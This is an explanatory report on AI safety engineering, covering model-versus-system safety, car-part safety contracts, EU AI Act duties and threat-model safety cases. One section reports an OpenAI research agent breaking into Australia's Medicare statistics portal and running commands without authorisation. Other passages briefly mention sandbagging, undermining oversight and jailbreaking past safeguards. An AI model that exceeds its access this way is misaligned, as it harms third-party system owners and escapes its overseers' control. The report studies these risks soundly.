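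Shared faults also undermine redundancy. If a hospital replaces its pharmacist with a second AI tool that misses 1 per cent of errors in general, the permitted error rate for the first tool appears to stay at one in 10,000. But if both tools run on the same underlying model, the second might miss half of the errors that the first one makes. The permitted rate would then fall to one in 500,000, which is fifty times stricter. The hospital may not know that its two suppliers buy from the same developer.

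### The Medicare portal

Sometimes the affected system belongs to someone who is neither a user nor a customer. Early on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into Medicare's statistics service and retrieved both public and non-public data.

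OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

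A conventional hazard analysis of this task would probably have listed wrong figures and misread tables. It might have included the Medicare portal as a source of data, but hardly as something an agent could harm while answering a question about spending. Services Australia kept an inbox for reports of security weaknesses, so it evidently expected that its sites might have some, but it did not know about the project. Nothing published suggests that anyone had analysed what this agent might do to this portal. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it wrote to Services Australia on 10 September.

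The case is less direct evidence about models sold without a system than it appears, because OpenAI ran the agent itself and could have analysed the whole arrangement as a system. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) places the unauthorised access in "internal training and evaluation", so no unknown customer was involved. The failure was in the boundary, which took too little account of the other computers the agent could reach. A public release makes the same problem harder, because customers then set the tasks and the developer may never learn what they were.

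The portal was not an isolated case. OpenAI named four Australian agencies whose sites its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). It had already disclosed unexpected interactions with American government sites (ABC News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). These incidents don't fit well into the old division between safety accidents and security events. In the Medicare case, an agent intruded with no malicious person behind it and caused damage by working competently.

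Australian authorities have since proposed responsibilities for both service owners and AI companies. On 11 August 2026, a month before OpenAI's email arrived, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, advised organisations with online services to consider that agents might find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale. These organisations know their services' weaknesses but not the agents' tasks. A government review later suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models engage in harmful conduct, if the companies have not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. What counts as reasonable would depend on which harms a company should have foreseen, so a court might do part of the missing hazard analysis after the harm has occurred.

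### The phishing email

The best-known argument that developers cannot solve these problems inside the model concerns misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, had found in small tests of their own that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The emails were tailored to their recipients using public information. The argument runs roughly as follows:

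1. The text of a phishing email need not be malicious. It may mention an urgent deadline on a real project and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link.
2. The person who asks the model for the email does not have to show it the attachment or the page.
3. The model may therefore receive the same request from a criminal and from an honest marketer, and it has no basis for treating them differently.
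4. It can be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refuses to write emails, which would be a large loss to everyone else.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the safety of such a model depends on more than the model itself, and that the main defences against misuse have to be outside it. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work whoever or whatever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biological weapons, where most of the questions a terrorist would ask concern ordinary biology. They also apply it to disinformation, citing research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the impact of false content. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise real news stories for somebody who then added misleading context.

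Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They leave out people's reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they accept that studying models makes sense. The drug-dose example suggests a limit to that concession. Tests of a model can show where it errs, but the tolerable error rate still depends on the pharmacist and the patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that some content is bad however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. Many developers still have their models refuse all requests for nudes, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade-off.

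That correction weakens the argument's last premise more than they acknowledge. If a blanket refusal is sometimes worth its cost, the model's ignorance of the context does not settle the matter. Let *p* be the share of indistinguishable requests that come from people who mean harm, *H* the harm that refusing one of them would prevent, and *B* the benefit that a refusal costs an honest user. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

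*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, refusal is justified only if the harm it prevents, *H*, is about 10,000 times as large as an honest user's benefit. Since criminals can write emails themselves, *H* is small and refusal makes no sense. For detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands, *H* might be large enough to justify refusing many honest biologists. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was not, because the information was readily available on the internet and the hard part was the laboratory work. Their view depends on what models could add in early 2024, and better models could make it false without changing the reasoning about phishing.

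The premise that a model does not receive the context also holds less often than it did. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined somebody asking for one email at a time. An agent that chooses the victim, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the whole fraud in its inputs, and its developer can reasonably require it to refuse. A criminal can still divide the work among several accounts so that no single session looks suspicious, though this takes effort and leaves traces. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is easier to investigate an account with hundreds of queries than to judge each query alone. But those investigations are a safeguard of the hosted service, and a developer cannot carry them out when people run its published weights on their own computers.

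### "Safe general-purpose AI"

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, reaches a broader conclusion through a different argument. He follows Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, in treating safety as a property of a whole system, which engineers can determine only by examining all the components together with their environment. Reliability, meaning how consistently a part does its job, can belong to a single component. Dobbe gives two examples to show that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, although many people assume that a more reliable model is a safer one. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and help its owners persecute a minority. A weather model used in aviation may be wrong fairly often without endangering anyone, because new measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes.

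Dobbe next argues that people can express safety goals only for a whole system and must then translate them into requirements on the model. A general-purpose model on its own has no enclosing system. Without that context, he says, "we cannot make any claims on safety", so "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the premises allow. If safety belongs only to systems, then a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, just as a bolt is neither until somebody knows what it holds together. Dobbe also asks whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe and answers, "In some ways, yes". That answer needs a separate argument, which he bases on what Leveson called the curse of flexibility. Software lacks the physical limits of steel, so its makers keep adding functions and patches until people can no longer understand the result. According to Leveson,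 the worst problems come when nobody knows what a program is meant to do, or "even what it should not do". Dobbe adds that building products on a bought-in model increases the distance between the programmers and the people who know the setting.

This second argument depends on facts about complexity and could be stronger for some products than for others. It supports his practical advice that many safety-critical products should use simpler, purpose-built models or no AI at all. Some of these products may still be able to use a general-purpose model, despite the oxymoron. A hospital that builds one into a dosing tool has a system to analyse, and it may find that the pharmacist and a fixed table of maximum doses make the tool acceptable. But it must repeat the analysis for every new use, and perhaps after every update.

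### Dangerous outputs and improvable traits

One reply to both arguments is that some outputs are dangerous in nearly every context, so a developer can forbid them without knowing the use. Narayanan and Kapoor list exceptions of this kind, and Dobbe allows that people may establish that certain outputs are "fundamentally unsafe", in which case they should reconsider using the model at all. In the inequality above, *p* is close to 1 or *H* is very large for these outputs.

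The reply justifies some firm prohibitions, and testers can check whether a model follows them. However, it does not make safety a property of the model, because the developer still needs to estimate who asks for such things, what they could do with the answers and what else is available to them. These are facts about the world, and they may change. The reply also covers few cases, because most dangerous knowledge has honest uses. For example, the commands that opened the Medicare portal might have been harmless on a server whose owner had asked for a security test.

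In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies more generally to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is sensible advice on where to intervene, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept most of it, since they say outright that testing and aligning models is not useless. But it does not address where anyone can judge whether the result is safe.

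Still, a developer can reduce some undesirable traits in the model itself, such as a tendency to invent facts, to follow instructions hidden in documents or to break into websites when a search fails. Each improvement then reaches every product built on the model, just as a fault would, and may be the only protection in products whose makers do no safety analysis of their own. The developer can be fairly confident that less of these traits is better, even without knowing how the model will be used.

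Without knowing how a model will be used, its developer cannot determine when its errors are rare enough. Fewer invented doses are better for both a pharmacist and an unsupervised patient, but whether one in 10,000 is few enough depends on their circumstances. Improvements can also cause problems downstream. Shaw reports that fixing a bug in software that measures wafers in a semiconductor factory could cause new errors, because other users had already found the bug and were compensating for it. Similarly, a clinic that had learned to subtract a tenth from a model's inflated doses would give too little once the developer corrected them.

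Even the direction is less certain when the trait is an ability. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and these testers want a model that is good at breaking in. The developer could require the model to attempt a break-in only with the network owner's permission, which would have ruled out what happened at Services Australia. But a tester with a genuine contract and a criminal with a forged one can give the model the same text.

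## Assuming a context for a component whose users are unknown

Makers of car parts often have to design a safety-related component before they know which car it will go into. A chip manufacturer may sell the same microcontroller for brakes, steering and seat heating, and it cannot wait for every carmaker's hazard analysis. It therefore makes assumptions about the car, records them and designs the chip to fit them. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls a part developed this way a safety element out of context, or SEooC. If the method also worked for general-purpose models, their developers could derive requirements from assumed settings and leave integrators to check whether their actual settings match.

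### Designing a part for an imagined car

The standard's guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), include a chapter on the method, with examples for a whole system, a hardware component and a software component. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical manufacturers' association, explains how buyers should use a part developed this way.

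The supplier first decides on the assumed safety requirements, which are those a carmaker would probably place on the part. It also lists the assumptions of use, which are the conditions the car must meet for the part to work safely. It then builds the part, writes a safety case showing that the part meets the assumed requirements, and publishes the requirements and assumptions in a safety manual.

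The integrator, usually a carmaker or a larger supplier, analyses the hazards of the real car and derives requirements from them. It must then verify that the requirements assumed for the part match its own and that the car meets the assumptions of use. If either check fails, the part is unsuitable or the integrator has to add other safety measures. ZVEI warns that companies easily overlook this work when they decide to buy a ready-made part.

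Engineers can write the arrangement as an assume-guarantee contract. Let A be the assumptions of use, G the behaviour that the supplier guarantees, and R the requirement that the integrator has derived from the real car. The argument then has three steps:

1. If A holds, the part satisfies G. (The supplier shows this.)
2. A holds in the real car. (The integrator shows this.)
3. Any part that satisfies G also satisfies R. (The integrator shows this too.)

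The part therefore satisfies R in the real car. The integrator does not need to know how the part works, which makes the method attractive for neural networks, whose workings even their developers understand poorly. If A is false, the supplier's statement is still true, but the integrator cannot infer from it whether the part will work or fail badly.

### A lifting arm on two machines

In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues wrote such contracts for software that moves a wheel loader's lifting arm to a stored position. One requirement they assumed was that the arm stop within 0.04 radians of that position, which would be about 12 centimetres at the tip of a three-metre arm.

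| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics deviate by at most 0.01, and the stored position adds no error |
| Guarantee | If the software's own command is accurate to 0.01 radians, the arm stops within 0.04 radians of the stored position |

The permitted errors of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 add up to exactly 0.04. Šljivo and colleagues then considered the same software in two machines. The smaller loader often works outside construction sites, on tasks that need precision. It has a better angle sensor and a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position, so the assumptions hold and its engineers can use the guarantee.

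In the larger loader, the assumption about the hydraulics fails. If they deviated by, say, 0.05 radians, the errors could reach 0.08, twice the limit. However, this machine works on closed sites and its tasks need little precision, so an inaccurate stop is not hazardous. Its engineers therefore reclassified the requirement as a quality requirement and left it out of the safety argument. Only someone with the larger machine's hazard analysis could have known that the failed assumption was harmless.

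Šljivo and colleagues call this a weak contract, because a machine needs to satisfy it only where the guarantee matters. A strong contract has assumptions that every machine must satisfy. For example, the software switches off automatic positioning above a set speed, and whoever configures it must set that speed to 20 km/h or lower. The larger loader uses 20 km/h and the smaller one uses 10 km/h. Some assumptions were also too expensive to meet. One weak contract assumed that the sensor and the stored position never give a wrong value, and not even the smaller loader satisfied it.

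The method has drawbacks in its own industry too. Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012) found in *Safety Element out of Context* that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to settle who in the supply chain is responsible for what.

### The electric motor

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) also report that, in their experience with a motor for electric vehicles, covering its possible uses was harder than analysing its actual design. One possible reason is that the same fault can have different effects in different vehicles. Sudden excess torque makes a car surge forward if the motor drives a whole axle, but can pull the car sideways into oncoming traffic if each wheel has its own motor. The supplier has to consider such arrangements without knowing which of them anyone will build.

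Listing the uses was already the hard part for the motor, even though a motor has essentially one output, torque, and always ends up in a vehicle. A language model can output any text, and that text can go anywhere, so nobody should expect a developer to list the model's uses just by working more carefully.

McDermid and colleagues use the word "downstream" for traditional safety work, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream work considers matters beyond any particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. They liken the analysis of a SEooC to capability evaluations, in which developers and outside evaluators test what a model can do. Both take place before anyone has chosen the application.

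The comparison is useful, but the analysis of a SEooC produces a conditional statement that an integrator can apply, whereas an evaluation usually produces a score, such as 90 per cent of a set of medical questions answered correctly. To turn that score into a contract for a clinic, somebody has to add the assumptions that the clinic's questions resemble those in the test and that the clinic uses the same version of the model with the same instructions and tools. Evaluations of bomb-making ability are even further from a contract, since no integrator needs a guaranteed level of that ability.

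### A safety manual for a language model

A developer could write a proper contract for one use. Take the invented hospital figures again, where at most one harmful error per million queries may reach a patient, and where the model errs on one in 1,000 questions about children's doses and almost never on adults'. The contract might read as follows:

- **Assumptions:** the integrator uses the tested version of the model with the tested instructions; no more than one question in ten concerns a child; and a pharmacist reads every answer and catches at least 99 per cent of the errors.
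- **Guarantee:** at most one harmful error per million queries reaches a patient.

The figures meet the limit, because 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 is one in a million. The general hospital, where one question in 20 concerns a child, meets the assumption about children's questions. The children's hospital does not, and it can see from the contract why it cannot rely on the guarantee. If the general hospital's pharmacist caught only 90 per cent of the errors, that hospital would reach five times the limit.

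The hospital can check these assumptions by counting the questions about children and by planting known errors among the answers to see how many the pharmacist finds. If the pharmacist catches 300 planted errors in a row, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the catch rate is at least 99 per cent. The scheme therefore works for a single, well-described use. Every other use would need its own contract and tests, and the developer could not write these for uses it had not thought of.

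The documents developers publish cover parts of such a contract. A usage policy lists the rules customers accept, which may forbid fraud or require a qualified person to review medical advice. These rules work like assumptions of use, but developers do not usually state what error rate customers can expect if they follow them. Model documentation, often called a model card or system card, reports test results and known weaknesses. This is closer to a guarantee, but it mostly omits the conditions under which the results would carry over to a customer's product.

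### What EU law makes developers tell integrators

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to share some of this information. *Recital 101* explains that companies building on a general-purpose model need to understand it, both to integrate it and to meet their own legal obligations. The main provision, *Article 53*, currently requires the model's provider to give these companies documentation that lets them have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The provider may still protect its trade secrets. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the Act classes the model as carrying systemic risk.

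The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policies;
- how the model interacts with other hardware and software;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the data used for training, testing and validation.

Much of this is material for what safety engineers call assumptions of use. The list has no entry for failure rates or evaluation results, so it contains almost nothing that could serve as a guarantee. The Act does require providers to document their evaluation results, but in a separate file that they give to the authorities on request.

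The list is only a minimum, and the general duty to explain limitations might oblige a provider to disclose more. Integrators can also ask for further information. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which providers may sign to help show compliance, normally requires signatories to supply what an integrator needs within 14 days of the request. The hospital could therefore ask how often the model gets children's doses wrong, but the developer can only answer if it has tested that.

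The Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI used in hiring or credit assessment. Under *Article 25* (the European Commission's text, which includes amendments from July 2026), a company that adapts somebody else's AI system to a high-risk purpose takes over the legal role of provider. The Act's closest equivalent to a safety manual is the original provider's duty to tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, give it access for testing.

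But the duty lapses if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Excluding a use is legitimate in the car industry too, and an honest exclusion is better than an unsupported guarantee. Under the Act, however, the exclusion also removes the information an integrator could have used to judge the danger. A provider that excludes every demanding use can hardly break its contract, but the contract is of little help to anyone who has such a use.

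A separate paragraph covers companies that supply models or other components for high-risk systems. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access that it needs to comply with the Act, and this paragraph contains no such opt-out. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act says little about what the agreement must contain. Schnurr sees an advantage in the flexibility, but also a risk that suppliers who find the duty unclear or excessive will keep their products out of fields such as medicine. (The think tank that published the paper counts Apple and Microsoft among its members, though it states that they bear no responsibility for the content.)

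These rules have had little chance to work. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July amendments postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. Obligations for stand-alone uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from August 2028.

### Who checks the assumptions

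An assumption of use is worth writing down only if an integrator could find that its product violates it. An engineer can measure, for example, whether hydraulics deviate by more than 0.01 radians. If a developer states that its model is intended for "writing, analysis and coding", no integrator will find a violation, so the statement protects nobody. Usage policies are often more definite, because lawyers need to know when a customer has broken them. Even so, "a qualified person must review the output" doesn't specify how many errors that person has to catch, which is the figure the hospital example depended on.

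In the car industry, the integrator checks that the context assumed for a component matches the actual product, and reviewers, auditors and an independent assessor look at the result. According to ZVEI, most contracts for automotive electronics require compliance with ISO 26262, and companies that sell unsafe products face compensation claims, while their staff may face prison. For an AI product outside the regulated fields, usually nobody has to record that they compared the product with the model's documentation.

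The supply chain can also be longer than the safety manual assumes. Schnurr describes integrators who reach a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Others build on an intermediate product, such as an assistant that runs on another company's model, and the assistant's provider may itself lack full information about that model. An agent can add a supplier while it is running. If it calls a search engine, the search engine's owner may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system.

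Many people use models without any integrator, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledge. A parent who asks a chat assistant about a child's medicine has probably clicked to accept some terms but has not analysed any hazards. Others are affected without having accepted anything. Services Australia, for example, had not agreed to any usage policy when OpenAI's agent broke into its Medicare website.

Assumptions of use fail most completely against users who intend harm. Suppose the developer's contract includes the assumption that users do not mean to hurt anyone. When a poisoner asks for a lethal dose, that assumption is false, so the developer has not broken the contract even if the victim dies. A carmaker gains nothing from overheating a motor, so the motor's supplier can mostly rely on it to want the supplier's assumptions to hold. An attacker, however, looks for the conditions under which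 the guarantee fails and creates them.

A ban on malicious use gives the developer grounds to close an account and may help a court assign blame, but it cannot serve as a premise in an argument that misuse will not happen. To make that argument, the developer would have to replace the assumption about users' intentions with measures it can enforce, such as checks on who gets an account. It can enforce such measures only while it runs the service itself.

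### What the integrator cannot see

Unlike the developer, an integrator such as the hospital can derive a requirement on the model in the classical way, but it must then show that the model meets it. AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning components, calls for evidence about the training data and the training process, which the buyer of a closed model does not have. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) observe that the development of such models can be too complex for established methods.

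*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what is lost. Researchers had trained a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs raises blood pressure, and a sudden large change in its dose can injure the patient. The model recommended such changes in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians made them in 3 per cent of the same cases. The researchers retrained the model with the relative change in dose as an input and a loss function that penalised large changes, which reduced the model's share to 8 per cent.

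These researchers could trace a clinical hazard to a term in the training function and change it. A hospital that uses a closed model through an API can instead test its answers, reword its instructions and enforce a fixed dose limit outside the model. Sometimes it can also train the model further through the developer's service, but then the developer's tests were run on a different model from the one in the product. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies that modify a model do not automatically take on all the duties of its provider. It is possible, then, that nobody has to repeat the tests on the modified model unless the product itself falls under stricter rules.

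A model's surplus abilities are also hard to disable. A SEooC often contains functions that a particular car does not need, and ISO 26262 accepts them if the integrator can ensure that they are inactive. ZVEI lists ways to do this, such as measuring which parts of the code run to check that the application uses only the intended functions. Aviation projects go further and remove the unused code. A dosing tool does not need its model's ability to write phishing emails or to follow instructions hidden in a patient's file, but neither ability is in separate code that the hospital could delete or monitor. The hospital can tell the model to refuse and test whether it does, but this gives much weaker evidence that the abilities will stay inactive than removing code would.

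### Deviation classes

McDermid and colleagues propose a way to pass upstream findings on to integrators. It builds on HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which chemical engineers developed to search plants for hazards. The engineers go through the plant's diagram and combine each flow with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "more flow" in a pipe, they ask what could cause it, whether a tank would overflow and what would stop it.

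Under the proposal, upstream work on a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model would identify "GPAI deviation classes", which are general ways the model's behaviour can depart from what people want. Downstream engineers would then use the guidewords to work out what each class means in their own system. McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with road signs in France and Germany. The row below uses the same setting with invented details.

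| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation class (from the developer) | The model applies one country's conventions in another country |
| Guideword | Other than |
| Meaning in this car | The model expects the white town signs used in France, and takes a yellow German town sign for a direction sign |
| Hazard | The car enters the town at 100 km/h, where the limit is 50 |
| Requirement | The car must also read the speed limit from a map, and obey the lower figure if the two disagree |

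The developer could supply the first entry without knowing anything about cars, and the integrator could supply the rest without seeing inside the model. Another integrator could use the same class quite differently. For the maker of a tool that calculates insulin doses, "other than" would mean a blood glucose reading in the wrong unit. American laboratories usually report glucose in milligrams per decilitre and British ones in millimoles per litre, and the figures differ by a factor of about 18.

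The integrator can learn from the deviation class what kind of error to expect, but not how often it will occur on German roads. To decide whether the map is a sufficient safeguard, the integrator would have to measure that rate itself, as the makers of traffic-sign detectors do. The developer's list may also be incomplete, since people keep discovering weaknesses after a model's release. And a class as broad as "the model states falsehoods" would hardly help an engineer find any hazard they wouldn't have found through ordinary caution.

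McDermid and colleagues call their idea speculative, but it is more promising than asking developers to imagine every use, because it divides the work according to what each side can know. A good test would be to give one group of engineers a list of deviation classes and another group only the usual documentation, then compare the hazards they find in the same product.

### The BIG argument

The findings from both sides still have to come together in one safety case. McDermid and colleagues suggest a modular safety case, in which separate arguments support one another, and all three also helped to write the BIG argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues divide the case into four kinds of module:

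- The **ethics argument** weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, and asks who benefits and who bears the risk.
- The **system safety argument** covers the product in its setting, including its hazards, its architecture and the people who supervise it.
- The **purpose-specific model argument** covers a model trained and tested for a defined task, and follows AMLAS.
- The **general-purpose model argument** considers a model's capabilities one by one. For each, it argues that the model is unable to cause unacceptable outcomes or that controls reduce the risk.

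A system safety argument can rest on a general-purpose model argument or a purpose-specific one. If a purpose-specific model builds on a general-purpose model, their arguments can be linked. For the hospital's dosing tool, the general-purpose argument would include the developer's evaluations. The purpose-specific argument would include the hospital's tests on its own questions and the reasons for having the model look up doses in the hospital's drug handbook before answering. The system argument would cover the pharmacist's role.

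Habli and colleagues do not expect the general-purpose argument to establish safety by itself. Some behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to ensure with high confidence that models do not exhibit these behaviours, without calling the behaviours safe or unsafe. Developers would then assess the safety risk once the context is known. This approach gives developers something definite to demonstrate and avoids Dobbe's objection that nobody can make claims about safety without a context.

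The weak point is the optional link. In a SEooC, the supplier's guarantee has to match one of the integrator's requirements. The top claim of the general-purpose argument is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, and the sketch concentrates on misuse and loss of control. The hospital needs to know how accurately the model calculates doses, and sound evidence that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon does not show this. Both arguments could therefore be correct without either supporting the other. Deviation classes might fill the gap if developers looked for ordinary errors as thoroughly as for catastrophic abilities.

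None of the paper's eight worked examples tests the link, because none follows a general-purpose model into a product. Seven concern narrow models or particular settings, such as a satellite that detects wildfires and a robot that helps people dress. The eighth is a pre-release government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that attackers could get past the model's safeguards. Habli and colleagues write that safety arguments for frontier models are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny, and call for case studies on real systems.

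The theory for combining contracts is also unfinished. Suppose the dosing tool's search component finds the right page of the handbook in at least 99.9 per cent of cases, and the model, given the right page, states the correct dose in at least 99.9 per cent. Together these guarantees support a correct dose in only about 99.8 per cent of cases, far short of what an unsupervised patient would need. They also don't cover what happens when the model is given the wrong page: it might detect the mistake, or it might state a dose for the wrong drug. If the developer updates the model, the hospital can keep its evidence about the search component but has to measure again how often the model states the correct dose when given the right page.

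Researchers working on simpler components have met the same difficulty. *CUBICS* (2026) presents a method that gives a machine-learning component a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain or wind, and refines it as data come in. The paper evaluates the method on individual components and leaves contracts that span several components to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) envisages that engineers who replace a general-purpose model in a machine would have to renew only the affected contracts and evidence. According to the paper, this needs stronger theories of how uncertainty passes between components and of how to renew part of an assurance argument after an update.

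## Threat models in place of a system hazard analysis

Assumptions of use don't protect against people who mean harm, so developers of frontier models have also tried starting from the harm. They choose a severe harm to society, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity. They then describe who or what could cause it and by which steps, and ask which steps the model would make easier. The result is a threat model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the term mainly to paths that involve an adversary and calls the wider activity risk modelling. Other writers also use "threat model" for harm that a model might cause by itself.

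This approach does not require the developer to list the model's uses. If the developer can show that no use of the model could help anyone black out a city, they can rule out that harm without knowing whether the customers are hospitals or novelists.

### Fault trees and attackers

The closest classical method is the fault tree. Engineers start from one undesired event, the top event, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur and with an OR gate if any one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first large-scale use of the method as the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

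In the earlier syringe pump calculation, an uncorrected overdose requires key bounce AND a nurse who misses it AND a dose check that misses it. A threat model can have much the same form. Suppose an attack has four steps and an amateur has a one in ten chance of completing each. The whole attack then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If a model raises the amateur's chance to one in two on two of the steps, the attack succeeds once in 400 attempts, which is 25 times as often. This increase is the model's uplift. But if the amateur has no chance at one of the other steps, perhaps because it needs equipment they cannot get, the model's help makes no difference.

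A threat model therefore has the causal paths of a fault tree but not its stable failure rates. Engineers can measure how often a keypad fails, but attackers learn from their failures. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phisher's first 100 failed attempts inform the next one, so a calculation that treats the attempts as independent understates the risk of an eventual breach. Attackers also choose among paths. Removing the most likely cause of a pump fault does not make the other causes more likely, but attackers who find one path blocked will try another.

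Jackson and colleagues observe that a threat model also lacks the bounded system that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace work with. Touzet and colleagues outline a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches include convincing fakes, human overseers who fail to detect them, messages targeted at persuadable voters, and recommendation algorithms that amplify the content. Engineers can derive the gates in a pump's fault tree from the pump's design, but an election has no such design. Read literally, the gates in this example make amplification alone enough to destabilise the election, which is presumably unintended.

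The meaning of "hazard" changes too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a hazard as the source of risk, which for AI is often "a model's capability, property, or tendency". This is close to the broad ISO/IEC definition. Feakins and colleagues compare a threat model to a hazardous event in the same ISO/IEC vocabulary. On either reading, a capability is only a source of risk, as Jackson and colleagues and Touzet and colleagues both stress. The ability to find software flaws harms nobody until someone uses it on a system that has such flaws. The simplest safety argument for a frontier model is that it lacks the dangerous capability, so that source of risk is absent. The pump's designer could not make the equivalent argument because the drug could not be removed.

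### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four types and illustrated them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model could cause a catastrophe, but the measures around it prevent this.
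- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says the diamond is secure. A credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

An inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and removes every restriction. It does not need an enclosing system because the developer assumes the worst realistic context, rather than a likely one as the supplier of a car part does.

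Clymer and colleagues begin with a red team, people who play the attacker and list strategies for causing the harm. For each strategy, the red team designs a proxy task, a safe test chosen so that a model that fails it could not carry out the strategy. Testing directly whether a model can help terrorists develop a biological weapon would be dangerous, so one proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of related questions correctly. The developer then has to show that the model fails the task and will keep failing it for as long as people can use the model.

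The red lines in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues rest on the same argument. They considered this argument already implicit in several companies' safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing the risks of frontier models. Their sketch also includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer needs a new safety case.

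Experts set the red lines in this sketch, and no calculation connects those lines to the sketch's limit of one in ten million per year. Buhl and colleagues recognise this gap and write that a safety case must justify its thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough. Engineers demand the same justification for a requirement on a pump's software.

### A template for cyber attacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed early version of the argument. It covers a hypothetical AI system and one kind of harm, cyberattacks, chosen because their risks are already fairly well understood. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. The table follows the argument from the top claim down to the test results.

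| Link | Claim | What justifies it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The case covers both conventional and novel attacks | A novel attack does its harm before the developer can react |
| Risk models | The system cannot raise a given attacker to a higher level of skill | Published research on risks, and outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
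| Proxy tasks | The system stays below set scores on two suites of exercises | Experiments with people of known skill, and expert estimates | The developer picks tasks that the system does badly |
| Evaluation settings | The tests cover the ways in which an attacker would use the system | Expert review of the choice | Attackers use the system in a way that nobody tested |
| Results | The system scored below the limits when testers got the best out of it | Test records, independent review and further training | Attackers have better data or methods than the testers |

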